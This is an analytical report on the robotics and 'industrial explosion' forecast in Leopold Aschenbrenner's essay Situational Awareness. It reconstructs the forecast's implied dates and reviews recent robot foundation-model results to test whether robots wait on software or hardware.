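# The industrial explosion in Situational Awareness and its dating

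## What the essay says about robots and factories

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published on 4 June 2024, is a 165-page essay about the future of artificial intelligence. Aschenbrenner had previously worked at OpenAI on a team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He predicts that AI will match human experts at remote work within a few years and far outstrip them by the end of the decade. Most of the essay deals with software, chips, security and rivalry with China. A small part deals with robots and is the basis for his prediction that factories will run without people, build more factories like themselves, and give their owners an overwhelming economic and military lead.

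Aschenbrenner also invests based on his forecast. He launched a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, in July 2024, and Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, when the essay appeared, that he was not a disinterested party. Son (2026) reported for CNBC, in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, that the fund's assets peaked at $45 billion in July 2026 and fell to around $10 billion by the end of that month, after chip shares fell and lenders demanded more collateral. The fund had to sell its debt-financed shares at a discount to Citadel, a larger hedge fund firm. A week later it made a $400 million bet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* describes how it then built a substantial new portfolio of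 AI shares and options. In November, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reported that he was exploring a fuller rebuild, again with borrowed money.

### What the terms mean

The rest of the argument depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI). In his first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner complains that people use the term loosely. His test is whether an AI system could do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer. He expects such a system to handle more or less any job that a person can do remotely, but remarks that robotics might take longer. AGI in his sense can therefore arrive before robots work well, and a reader who takes it to mean "can do anything a human can" will misread the argument.

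An automated AI researcher is an AI system that does the whole job of a human machine-learning researcher. Aschenbrenner describes that job as reading the literature, thinking of questions, running experiments, interpreting the results and starting again, all on a computer. If enough of these systems work on AI, progress may speed up sharply, since each improvement also makes the automated researchers better. Aschenbrenner calls this an intelligence explosion, a phrase he takes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who used it in 1965. The explosion leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at all cognitive work.

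Aschenbrenner uses "industrial explosion" to mean very rapid growth of physical production once robots and AI replace human labour and robot factories build more robot factories. He never formally defines the term.

### The chain of claims

The forecast consists of seven claims. Most are in the second chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, and the last is stated in full in chapter IIId, *The Free World Must Prevail*. Aschenbrenner also goes through the whole sequence in about four minutes in Dwarkesh Patel's June 2024 podcast interview, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*.

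| Link | Where it appears | What Aschenbrenner offers for it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Chapter I | Trend lines in computing power and algorithms, over a full chapter |
| Automated AI research | Chapter II, main text | A calculation, and replies to five possible bottlenecks |
| Superintelligence | Chapter II, main text | Extrapolation from earlier generations of models |
| Robotics solved | Chapter II, the bullet "Solve robotics" and a reply to an objection | A short argument about software and hardware |
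| Factories without human workers | Chapter II, one sentence of the same bullet | Assertion |
| Explosive growth | Chapter II, the bullet "An industrial and economic explosion" and footnote 12 | A mechanism, and an appeal to economists' models |
| Dominance | Chapter II in brief, chapter IIId at length | A historical comparison for technology, one paragraph for production |

Aschenbrenner devotes nearly all of his supporting argument to the early steps in the chain. To estimate how many automated researchers could run at once, he supposes tens of millions of AI chips, converts them into text output at 2024 prices, and counts a human as thinking at 100 tokens (word fragments) a minute. That gives about 200 million human equivalents working day and night, or 100 million if half the chips go to experiments. Of the objections he considers, he thinks the most serious is that all these researchers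 would have to share limited computing power for their experiments, so he assumes only a tenfold speed-up from a roughly millionfold increase in effort. He states his inputs, so a critic can dispute each of them. Kannegieter (2024), an early critic, questioned the assumptions behind an early step, AGI by 2027, in *AI Timelines and National Security*.

In a bullet of about 60 words titled "Solve robotics", Aschenbrenner asserts that getting robots to work well is mainly a machine-learning problem and that automated AI researchers will probably solve it. He says factories will go from being run by people to having AI direct human workers, and soon to being run by robots alone. Later he answers the objection that robotics is so far behind that it will hold everything else back. He writes that he used to have some sympathy with this view, but now believes the hardware is progressing well and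 the harder problem is learning, because no stock of recorded robot movements compares with the internet text that language models train on. He grants a delay of perhaps a few years for the remaining research, for testing in the physical world, and for making the first robots before robots can build factories themselves.

The links need not happen in a strict order. Human engineers might get robots working before AGI arrives, and the reply to the objection allows for that. Factories might also expand before robots are ready. In the interview with Patel, Aschenbrenner describes workers in smart glasses and earbuds following an AI's instructions, so that anyone can do a skilled technician's job. He says this would immediately help American chip plants, which are short of skilled workers. He expects this phase to be very brief. A longer one could slow the expansion considerably, because AI-directed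 labour still needs people and a country cannot double its workforce in a year.

In footnote 12, Aschenbrenner uses the same limit to explain why factories that build factories do not already cover the planet. He says human labour is in fixed supply, a constraint that robots would remove. He calls the result "factorio-world", apparently after Factorio, a video game about building ever larger factories. In the bullet itself, he pictures robot factories spreading over the Nevada desert and economic growth of 30% a year or more, quite possibly with several doublings a year. He concedes that regulation and public resistance would slow this down, and guesses that military competition might remove these barriers for arms production. Chapter IIId gives a figure of tens of percent a year, far below several doublings, and Aschenbrenner does not reconcile the two.

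Patel used the same game, Factorio, to argue against him. A player can multiply coal output thousands of times in six hours, he said, whereas the real industrial revolution took centuries, and factories needed decades to reorganise around electric motors. He was doubting that millions of AI researchers could quickly learn to work together, but the point applies more strongly to factories. Aschenbrenner agreed that physical bottlenecks are easy to underrate, and replied that this is why the explosion begins in AI research, where they hardly apply, and broadens later. His reply is a fair explanation of where the explosion starts, but leaves open how fast factories would follow.

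Military dominance, the last step in the argument, has two supports. The main one is technology: superintelligent scientists would make a century's worth of military advances in less than a decade, leaving rivals as outclassed as Iraq was in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner even suggests that superhuman hacking might be enough, before any robots are built. The other support, which does depend on robots, is military equipment and supplies. A single paragraph of about 85 words in chapter IIId argues that solving robotics would lead to automated labour, then to a GDP that leaves rivals far behind within a decade, and then to millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Much of the military claim would therefore hold even without an industrial explosion.

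The country that leads in AI may not also lead in factories. Aschenbrenner told Patel that China builds something like 200 times more ships than the United States, and worried that China might let robot factories multiply freely while America held back. In that case one country would lead in AI and another in factories, whereas the essay mostly gives both advantages to the same country.

### How much of this Aschenbrenner argues

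The robot passages in chapter II, including the growth bullet and its footnote, come to about 580 words. With the paragraph in chapter IIId, the total is still little more than one per cent of the essay. The brevity is partly deliberate, since Aschenbrenner explains in the closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, that the series is about the present decade and that the 2030s are "a story for another time". He also writes there that he has almost certainly got important parts of the story wrong. Most of the industrial explosion would fall in the 2030s, so the essay contains only a sketch of it, alongside a much more detailed forecast about software.

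The sketch does support its claim that automated AI researchers will solve robotics. If a hundred million of them could speed up AI tenfold, they could presumably also work out how robots should learn. This inference is reasonable, but it is only as strong as the case for the automated researchers, and it applies only to the software. Aschenbrenner names no machine, price or failure rate to support his claim that the hardware is nearly solved. He writes of robots that move at ten times human speed or more, and in chapter IV, *The Project*, of AI systems and robots at ten to a hundred times human speed, but he gives no engineering to support either figure. He covers the step from a robot that works to a factory that needs no people in one sentence.

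### The data-centre buildout is a different forecast

The industrial explosion is easily confused with the essay's forecast of growth in AI computing clusters, because Aschenbrenner describes both in terms of factories and mobilisation. Chapter IIIa, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, covers the buildings, chips and electricity that AI companies need to train and run their models. In this forecast, the largest training cluster, the group of chips on which a company trains a single model, grows from about $500 million and 10 megawatts in 2022 to more than $1 trillion and 100 gigawatts around 2030. A cluster that size would use over a fifth of current American electricity production. Total world investment in AI would reach about $8 trillion a year.

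In Situational Awareness, human drillers, electricians and construction crews do all the work of expanding power and chip production. Aschenbrenner estimates that 100 gigawatts would take about 1,200 new gas wells, which 40 rigs could drill in less than a year, and that efficient gas plants take about two years to build. A large new chip plant costs around $20 billion, and the expansion would require dozens. He sees permits and climate commitments as the main obstacles in the United States and expects revenue from AI products to justify the expense. The essay mentions humanoid robots once, in a footnote, as a later development.

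The buildout comes before superintelligence and helps to produce it, while the industrial explosion comes afterwards and, in the essay's main scenario, depends on it. A data centre adds computing power but does not build the next data centre, whereas a robot factory would add to the workforce that builds more factories. Heavy spending on data centres is therefore good evidence for chapter IIIa but very little evidence about robots. If the buildout stalled, AGI and the robots might come later, but a successful buildout would not show that the robots will follow. Two of the hedge fund's holdings that Son names in the July sale are SK Hynix, which makes memory chips, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. Both are part of the buildout, so neither the fund's early gains nor its collapse tests the claim about factories.

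### Where the idea came from

The idea of an industrial explosion predates Situational Awareness, and Aschenbrenner credits several of the people he learned from. The table of growth rates in chapter II comes from work by the economist Robin Hanson, who treats economic history as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the last. The world economy took 230,000 years to double in the age of hunting, 860 years under farming, 58 in the age of science and commerce, and 15 under modern industry. Aschenbrenner adds a row for superintelligence, dated 2030 with a question mark, and leaves its doubling time blank. The table makes another jump easier to imagine but does not show what would cause one.

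The closest forerunner on robots is Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Aschenbrenner thanks for "formative discussions". In a 2023 interview on Patel's podcast, Shulman described how AI could turn existing industry to making robots and how quickly the number of robots might then double. The third source is Tom Davidson, who models economic growth under advanced AI. Aschenbrenner cites Davidson and Shulman together on the narrower question of whether research into algorithms yields enough progress to sustain an intelligence explosion, so the citation supports the software steps of the argument but not directly the claims about factories. The brevity of the robot passages should not count too heavily against the idea, since fuller versions exist elsewhere. However, agreement among people who worked the idea out in conversation with one another is weaker evidence than independent confirmation.

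### The order in which to test the links

The dates should be examined first, because without them no observation could count against the forecast. The second question is whether software or hardware holds robots back, since a sudden abundance of AI researchers would relieve a shortage of good algorithms much sooner than a shortage of good motors. If software is the obstacle, the third question is whether automated researchers could remove it when some of their experiments need physical machines. The time from a working robot to a robot-built factory is worth estimating only after these questions are answered, and this step has the least argument behind it. Economic growth depends on how fast those factories could copy themselves, and a country's lead over its rivals depends on that growth and on who owns the factories. The claims about new weapons and nuclear deterrence should be examined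 last and need a partly separate test, because they could hold even if the factories were never built.

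## Working out the dates

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner dates AGI, superintelligence and an American government AI project, but gives no date for the robots. He concedes only that robots might cause "a few years of delay", and says he does not expect more. To work out when the forecast could turn out wrong, a reader has to add that delay to one of his other dates. This gives a date between 2029 and about 2033, depending mostly on whether the count starts from AGI or from superintelligence.

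### The dates Aschenbrenner gives

| What happens | Date | Chapter |
|---|---|---|
| AI outpaces college graduates | 2025/26 | Introduction |
| AI can do an AI researcher's job (AGI) | By the end of 2027 | I |
| An American government AGI project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | IV |
| Superintelligence, main path | 2028 | II |
| Superintelligence, slower path | 2028/29 | II |
| The intelligence explosion is under way | 2028/29 | IV |
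| Superintelligence, latest date | By 2030 | IV and V |
| The present American arsenal is probably obsolete | By the early 2030s | IV |
| A century of technical progress | During the 2030s | II |
| The leader's GDP is far ahead of its rivals' | Within at most a decade, with no starting year | IIId |
| The world is unrecognisable | By the end of the 2030s | V |

No row mentions robots, and the dates become vaguer after superintelligence.

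In chapter I, Aschenbrenner derives the AGI date by counting orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. He finds roughly 4.5 to 6 of them between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He expects about five more in the four years to the end of 2027, with a range of three to six. If AGI needs all five, it would arrive in the middle of 2030 at a rate of three in four years, and in early 2027 at a rate of six. Aschenbrenner does not do this calculation, and it leaves out the gains he expects from better training methods and tools. Still, the uncertainty he admits in this one input is enough to move every later date by almost three years.

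The delay could also be much longer. Aschenbrenner argues that spending is growing, and chips and algorithms are improving, at a pace that cannot last beyond the early 2030s, so if AGI does not arrive within five to ten years, it may be a long way off. The robots would then be a long way off too, unless human engineers got them working without it.

Situational Awareness gives several dates for superintelligence. On the main path in chapter II, it arrives in 2028, a year after AGI. On the slower path, automated engineers with some blind spots speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026/27. In 2027/28, systems that can do more than 90% of a researcher's job at least triple the pace. In 2028/29, research reaches ten times the human pace and leads to superintelligence. Elsewhere in the chapter, Aschenbrenner expects the tenfold speed-up by 2028 but superintelligence only by the end of the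 decade.

In chapter IV, the intelligence explosion is under way in 2028/29 and superintelligence arrives by 2030. The chapters do not strictly conflict, since "by 2030" includes 2028. But quoting only chapter II gives a forecast one or two years earlier than quoting only chapter IV.

The timetable Aschenbrenner gave Patel is closer to chapter IV. His best guess was that true AGI would need a 10-gigawatt computing cluster, which he expected in 2028 or possibly sooner. He allowed perhaps another year to turn the model into a complete remote worker. By then the trillion-dollar cluster, which he dated to 2030, would be almost finished, and the intelligence explosion would begin. On that timetable, superintelligence would arrive in 2029 at the earliest, and more likely in 2030.

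### Five events that readers merge

The phrase "industrial explosion" invites a reader to look for a single date, but it covers several events that could be years apart.

| Event | What an observer would see | What Aschenbrenner offers as a date |
|---|---|---|
| Robots work well | Robots do varied factory work reliably, with no human operator | During the intelligence explosion, according to the interview |
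| Mass production starts | Output climbs from trial batches to large volumes | None, but it falls within the few years of delay |
| Robots build factories | A new plant goes up and starts running with robots doing nearly all the work | The end of the few years of delay |
| Growth reaches 30% a year | National accounts show it for a whole economy | None, beyond a general reference to the 2030s |
| The military balance shifts | One side could defeat the other's forces outright | By the early 2030s |

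The first three have to happen roughly in that order. Growth of 30% would come after the first robot-built factory, perhaps by years, because one new plant is too small to show up in a country's GDP. The shift in military power could come at almost any point, since superhuman hacking might cause it before robots have much effect.

The military date is also consistent with Aschenbrenner's other figures. In chapter IIId he fits a century of military progress into less than a decade, which is more than ten years of progress per year. At that rate, a country would need two or three years to gain the 20 to 30 years' advantage that he credits to the American-led coalition in the Gulf War. If superintelligence arrives between 2028 and 2030, the country would have that advantage between 2030 and 2033, in line with the "early 2030s" of chapter IV. The military shift would therefore come at about the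 same time as the first robot-built factories, before they could have made the leading economy much larger.

Separating the events also resolves an apparent contradiction in the interview. Aschenbrenner told Patel that AI researchers would figure out robotics during the intelligence explosion, and that the best uses of the new workforce would be to improve AI and solve robotics. About an hour later, he described the dangerous moment just after the explosion, when the leading country has superintelligence but does not yet have robots or factories in the desert. Both statements can be true if figuring out robotics means having working software and having robots means owning large numbers of them.

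### Adding the delay

Aschenbrenner's few years of delay include the time to make the first robots and continue until robots can build factories themselves. The sum is therefore a date for robot-built factories. The first good robot would come earlier, and 30% growth would come later. He does not define "a few", so this report assumes two to four years. Allowing five would add a year to every upper figure below.

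Let *A* be the year of AGI, *G* the gap between AGI and superintelligence, and *D* the delay that robots cause. If the delay starts at AGI, robots build factories in the year *A* + *D*. If it starts at superintelligence, they do so in *A* + *G* + *D*. With *A* at 2027, *G* at one to two years and *D* at two to four years, the results are:

- **Counted from AGI:** 2029 to 2031.
- **Counted from superintelligence:** 2030 to 2033.

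If superintelligence arrives only in 2030, the latest date that chapter IV allows, the range becomes 2032 to 2034.

Aschenbrenner does not make the starting point clear. In chapter I he expects automated AI engineers to remove the remaining obstacles to automating everything, which suggests counting from AGI. But chapter II lists "Solve robotics" among the things that happen as superintelligence spreads from AI research into other fields. He also says there that people may still be getting haircuts as usual while AI research speeds up, because robotics might not work yet. Counting from superintelligence fits these passages better, so 2030 to 2033 is the fairer reading of the essay.

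Aschenbrenner gives a figure for robots only in his interview with Patel, where he says that with superintelligence and two years, "you have the robots" and a 30-year technological lead. If superintelligence arrives in 2028 or 2029, the robots would follow in 2030 or 2031. The remark supports two years as the lower limit for the delay between superintelligence and the industrial explosion, although the robots would still have to build factories.

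Situational Awareness can also be read as implying an earlier date. If AI solves robotics during the intelligence explosion, robots would work well by 2028 or 2029, and the only remaining delay would be manufacturing them. The forecast of a century of progress in the 2030s also requires robots fairly early in the decade, because the workforce that is supposed to produce it includes robot technicians. If they arrived in 2036, they would miss more than half of the decade.

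All of these ranges are probably too early to be median estimates. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) quotes Aschenbrenner as saying that he tries to tell "the modal story", meaning the single most likely one, and that he is very uncertain about the 2030s. A step expected to take two years can run a decade late but at most two years early. Delays also accumulate. If AGI, superintelligence and robots each had an independent 70% chance of arriving on time, all three would be on time in only about a third of cases. The 70% is only an illustration, since Aschenbrenner gives no such probabilities.

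If no AI system can do a researcher's whole job by the end of 2027, Aschenbrenner's AGI date will have been wrong. His claim about robots could still be right, because it only covers the years after AGI or superintelligence arrives, whenever that is. If superintelligence came in 2029 and robots were still not building factories at the end of 2033, the claim about robots would be wrong, at least if "a few" years means no more than four.

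A reader who expects AGI later can move the range. In February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, gave even odds of AGI by 2033, according to *A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), a review of Aschenbrenner's predictions. Adding the two-to-four-year delay after AGI would put robot-built factories in 2035 to 2037. This adjustment is valid only if the definition of AGI leaves out physical skills, as Aschenbrenner's does. If the definition already required capable robots, part of the delay would be counted twice.

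### Another scenario with robot dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much shorter delay. In a September 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, his median date for superintelligence was 2029, and he expected a robot economy within months of it. That would mean 2029 or 2030, at the early end of Aschenbrenner's range. He expected AI to first coach millions of unskilled workers through construction and factory jobs by phone, while its owners bought car factories and converted them to make robots. Kokotajlo's median for superintelligence had been 2027 when he first published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how it might arrive. His 2029 date falls within Aschenbrenner's 2028 to 2030 range for superintelligence, so their robot dates differ because Kokotajlo expects the physical work to take months and Aschenbrenner expects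 it to take years.

### Dates that do not belong to the robots

The date most likely to mislead is 2030. Aschenbrenner's table, adapted from Hanson, gives "2030 A.D.?" as the date when superintelligence would begin to dominate. The entry is best read as a placeholder that shows where a new row might go. As a forecast, it would mean that a new kind of growth takes over the world economy in 2030, but by his own account of the delay, the first robot-built factories would be only just appearing then, or would still be some years away. He says in the caption only that superintelligence could start another shift in growth, and later in the chapter he calls the course of the 2030s hard to predict.

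A second mistake is to apply Aschenbrenner's 2027 date for AGI to robots, which his definition of AGI leaves out. In chapter II he imagines AGIs that do excellent research but cannot yet walk around the office or make coffee. His forecast could therefore be right even if robots are still clumsy at the end of 2027. Impressive robots in 2027 would not show that AGI had arrived either, since engineers might have built them without it.

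Two looser phrases are also easy to misread. Chapter II ends with the prediction that by the end of the decade "we'll likely be in the midst of it". Here "it" refers to the intelligence explosion and the period immediately after superintelligence, so the sentence makes no definite prediction about factories. The "few years of delay" begins only when AI can take over the research. Readers who instead count from June 2024, when the essay appeared, get 2026 to 2028 and could wrongly conclude that the forecast has already nearly failed.

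### What the retrospectives grade

Reviewers have been assessing the forecasts in *Situational Awareness* since its first anniversary, but they have almost entirely ignored those about robots. According to *A Two-Year Scorecard*, Nathan Delisle's audit of June 2025 checked growth in computing power and progress in algorithms and found Aschenbrenner's pace roughly right. Dubach judged the forecasts on evidence up to May 2026. Most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track, and most of those about politics had not come true or had gone the other way, but neither group included robots.

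AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) "mostly breeze[s] over" the chapter that contains the argument about robots, on the grounds that AI could bring disaster even if superintelligence came decades after AGI. That may be true, but the review doesn't examine the timing of the factories.

*How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) lists findings on infrastructure, benchmarks, AI agents, revenue, government, China and safety, but none on robots. Harris says the prediction of AGI by 2027 is unresolved, but looked more credible in March 2026 than six months earlier.

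*A Two-Year Scorecard*, from June 2026, comes closest to the subject. Of its eight predictions, three are on track, one is wrong, two are open and two are too early to grade. The last two are an intelligence explosion in 2027 to 2029 and "Superintelligence and decisive advantage, 2030s". The second of these merges two events that Aschenbrenner treats separately. He expects superintelligence before 2030 and the military advantage some years later, so the entry dates superintelligence later than he does. The scorecard lists the evidence that would change several of its verdicts, but lists none for these two predictions.

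AI did much of the work on two of these reviews. Harris states that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the substantive analysis, with two rounds of criticism from Google's Gemini, and that he contributed the prompts, framing and presentation. The scorecard estimates that AI probably generated more than 30% of its text, and it also relied heavily on Claude for research. The verdicts may still be right, but agreement among the three reviews is weaker evidence than agreement among independent reviewers, because the scorecard draws on both Harris and Delisle, and Claude gathered evidence for both Harris's review and the scorecard.

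The reviewers had an obvious reason to skip the robots, since the earliest date in the worked range is 2029. The scorecard's author also admits that concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, which tilts any such exercise towards numbers. The omission is therefore no evidence against the robot forecast, but it does mean that Aschenbrenner's good record on computing power is little evidence for it. Dubach argues that Aschenbrenner's stories with specific dates work well for processes that follow regular trends, such as spending on data centres, and badly for politics. Aschenbrenner could extend a decade of measurements for computing power, but he offers no comparable series for the reliability, price or output of robots, so his date for them is not based on a trend.

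One part of Aschenbrenner's claim, about how close robot hardware was to being solved in 2024, could be checked from the day the essay appeared, without waiting until 2029.

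## Checking whether robots wait on software or hardware

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calls robots "an ML [machine learning] algorithms problem". He thinks the hardware is nearly good enough and that robots mainly lack recorded movements to train on. He expects engineers to make up for this by starting with models already trained on images and text, then adding simulation, artificial data and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

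If motors, hands or sensors are holding robots back instead, automated AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for prototypes and wear tests, and a delay of two to four years would be harder to defend. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about whether humanoid robots are of so little use because of bad bodies or bad brains. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, leans towards the brains. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, thinks the bodies are a long way from ready too.

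### Keeping the robot and changing the controller

The most direct test is to keep the same robot and change only what controls it. In remote operation, a person moves the robot's arms with hand controllers or a matching pair of arms. The alternative is a robot policy, the learned program that turns a robot's sensor readings and instructions into movements.

| Remote human operator | Robot policy | What is probably missing |
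|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | Software |
| Fails | Fails | Hardware, or a better control link |
| Fails | Succeeds | Nothing for this task, since the control link held the operator back |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Nothing, unless speed, cost or wear rules the robot out |

Operators normally feel little or nothing of what the robot touches, and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. A failure may therefore be due to the link between operator and robot, which makes the hardware look worse than it is. Successes make the hardware look better than it is, because they cover one task for a few minutes and don't test whether the gripper would survive a year of shifts.

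*π0.7* (2026), a paper from the American start-up Physical Intelligence, compares a robot policy with human operators on the same hardware. The company had recorded people folding T-shirts with a small two-armed robot. It then had its π0.7 policy fold laundry with a pair of UR5e arms, much heavier industrial machines for which it had no laundry recordings. The policy's success rate matched that of operators who had an average of 375 hours' experience and were trying the task on the UR5e for the first time.

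On this task, then, the software no longer lags behind a human operator. The result doesn't show the limit of what the arms can do, because the operators would have improved with practice. But the UR5e has been on sale since 2018. If software from 2026 can fold laundry with it, the hardware for that job was ready well before Aschenbrenner wrote his essay.

### How engineers train a robot foundation model

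π0.7 is a robot foundation model, a large policy trained on many tasks and often many robots. Training usually begins with an existing model of images and text, which already recognises a teapot and knows that people fill it with water. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, π0.7 uses Google's Gemma 3 language model, with four billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and a smaller part with 860 million parameters that generates the movements. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces the method to Google's RT-2 model of 2023. Google's researchers trained a language model with vision on 130,000 robot demonstrations until it could turn a camera image and an instruction into positions and rotations for the gripper. The largest version managed only one to three commands a second.

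The demonstrations come mostly from remote operation. A person performs a task hundreds of times while a computer records, at each moment *t*, what the robot sensed (*o*) and what the operator made it do (*a*). Training adjusts the policy so that, given *o* and the instruction, it predicts something close to *a*. Pure imitation is weak because a small error puts the robot in a situation that no operator recorded, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. Even without that effect, a policy that completes each of 50 steps with an independent probability of 99% finishes the whole task only about 61% of the time. When Physical Intelligence introduced an earlier model, π*0.6, it wrote that demonstrations alone easily get a robot to succeed half the time but rarely get it to succeed every time.

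Simulation can supply far more practice than real robots can. Sim-to-real transfer, training a policy in simulation and then using it on a physical robot, works well for walking and flying but badly for handling objects. Friction and tiny deformations where a gripper meets an object are hard to measure and model, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

Engineers therefore finish the training on real machines. For π*0.6, people first corrected the robot's mistakes as it worked. The robot then practised by itself, and reinforcement learning strengthened the movements that led to success. Physical Intelligence later trained π0.7 on recordings of this practice, each labelled for speed and quality so that the model could learn from clumsy attempts without copying them. π0.7, a single general model, matched the specialist policies at folding laundry, making espresso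 and building boxes.

Other developers divide the work differently. Google DeepMind (2025) paired its Gemini Robotics 1.5 policy, which learns from several kinds of robot at once, with a separate model that reasons about the scene and plans the steps. Generalist AI, a start-up founded by former Google DeepMind scientists, uses no robots in the first stage and instead records people wearing cheap sensors on their hands.

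### New software on unchanged robots

Generalist AI's *GEN-1*, from April 2026, contains some of the strongest published results. The company first trained the model on half a million hours of recordings from its wearable devices and then on about one hour of robot data for each task. It compared GEN-1 with its predecessor GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 without such general training.

| Task | No general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
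|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 also folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models, and sometimes worked faster than the people who had demonstrated the task. Some of the slowness that people attribute to robot motors therefore comes from software.

Generalist AI chose these tasks and concedes that GEN-1 does not reach 99% success on everything it has tried. The company shows runs of more than 200 boxes and more than 200 vacuum cleaners "without intervention". A robot with a true success rate of exactly 99% would have a 13% chance of folding 200 boxes in a row without a failure. Either the true rates were higher than 99%, or the company picked good runs, or "without intervention" allows for failures that nobody had to fix.

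XDOF, a robot infrastructure company, uses a stricter procedure. Its Ember-0 test has 16 tasks for two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each, and people label the failures. 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 41.2% two months later. GPT-6.2 Astra spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Over 480 attempts, chance would typically move the average by only about two percentage points, so the gain is real. It came from changing the model, not the robot.

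Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 second. Both are general language models, not robot policies. The ranking combines results from many benchmarks into one rating, in which a model that leads another by *d* points has odds of 10^(*d*/400) to 1 of scoring higher on the same benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra's odds of outscoring π0, the best policy of October 2024, are about 100 to 1. The leading model's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled every five weeks since September. Odds of 100 to 1 do not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra is a hundred times more useful than π0.

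Playground's figures for finished work are much lower. *RoboDojo* (2026) is a benchmark for simulated and physical robots that includes precise insertion and instructions new to the robot. The best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest physical tasks, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground calculates that the model would finish nine in ten within a year at the pace since September, but only a quarter at the pace of the past two years. Most of the recent jump came from two models released eight days apart, so the faster forecast rests on little evidence. Williams also notes that GPT-6 Astra pauses for seconds at a time to reason and is far too large to run on board a robot.

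Unfamiliar surroundings are a harder test than repetition. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) called generalisation, meaning doing even a simple task in a new place or with new objects, the biggest challenge in robotics. A year later, the company's π0.7 model made a reasonable attempt at cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task nobody had demonstrated to it, but did not finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company found only two related episodes in training data collected in homes, in which a robot closed or moved an air fryer's basket. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, found that only two of six household tasks, laundry folding and tidying, had worked in unseen homes.

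### What a scaling law would add

Aschenbrenner had no measured trend in robotics to extrapolate. Generalist AI has since claimed, in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025), to have established scaling laws for robots, meaning that performance improves predictably as data and computing power grow. Such laws usually take the form *L* = (*D*₀/*D*)^α, where *L* is the model's prediction error, *D* is the amount of data, *D*₀ is a constant, and α determines how quickly the error falls as data grows.

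The practical meaning depends almost entirely on α, since halving the error would take ten times as much data if α were 0.3 and about a thousand times as much if it were 0.1. It also matters what *L* measures, because an error in predicting recorded movements is not the same as a rate of finished boxes. The rise from 64% to 99% between GEN-0 and GEN-1 can't be used to measure α, because the company also improved its algorithms and added reinforcement learning. There is now a trend in robot data, which Aschenbrenner didn't have in 2024, but there is not yet a trend in reliability that could date his forecast.

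### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of the package-sorting company Ambi Robotics, has estimated the size of the data shortage that Aschenbrenner describes. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the words and images used to train a large model. As a rough check for text alone, reading 15 trillion word fragments without a break at 330 a minute would take about 86,000 years. The largest set of robot demonstrations Goldberg knew of contained about one year of data, so the gap is 100,000 to 1. At that pace, he remarks, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

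Data collection has sped up. Generalist AI's half a million hours equal 57 years, which would cut the gap to about 1,750 to 1 if recordings of human hands count as robot data. If the total doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years in about 11 years. If it tripled every year, it would take about seven. More spending could shorten this. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports that the humanoid maker Figure is spending a billion dollars over a year to pay people to film their own chores. At an assumed $20 an hour, that would buy 50 million hours, or 5,700 years.

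Video may be less useful for training robots than its quantity suggests. Goldberg points out that YouTube holds some 35,000 years of video, but that extracting exact finger and object movements from a flat image is extremely difficult. Figure's robots had an early sixfold rise in their success at chores after a month, which suggests that the footage helps. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, the robots had succeeded at most 17% of the time before.

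Goldberg's calculation assumes that a robot needs as much data as a language model, which recent results make doubtful. In Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, the model succeeded 59% of the time across ten tasks after a single demonstration of each, and 83% after five minutes of data per task. GPT-6.2 Astra learned mostly from text, images and code, although Playground suspects that OpenAI also trained it specifically to control robots. A robot that starts with this much general knowledge may need far less than 100,000 years of movement data.

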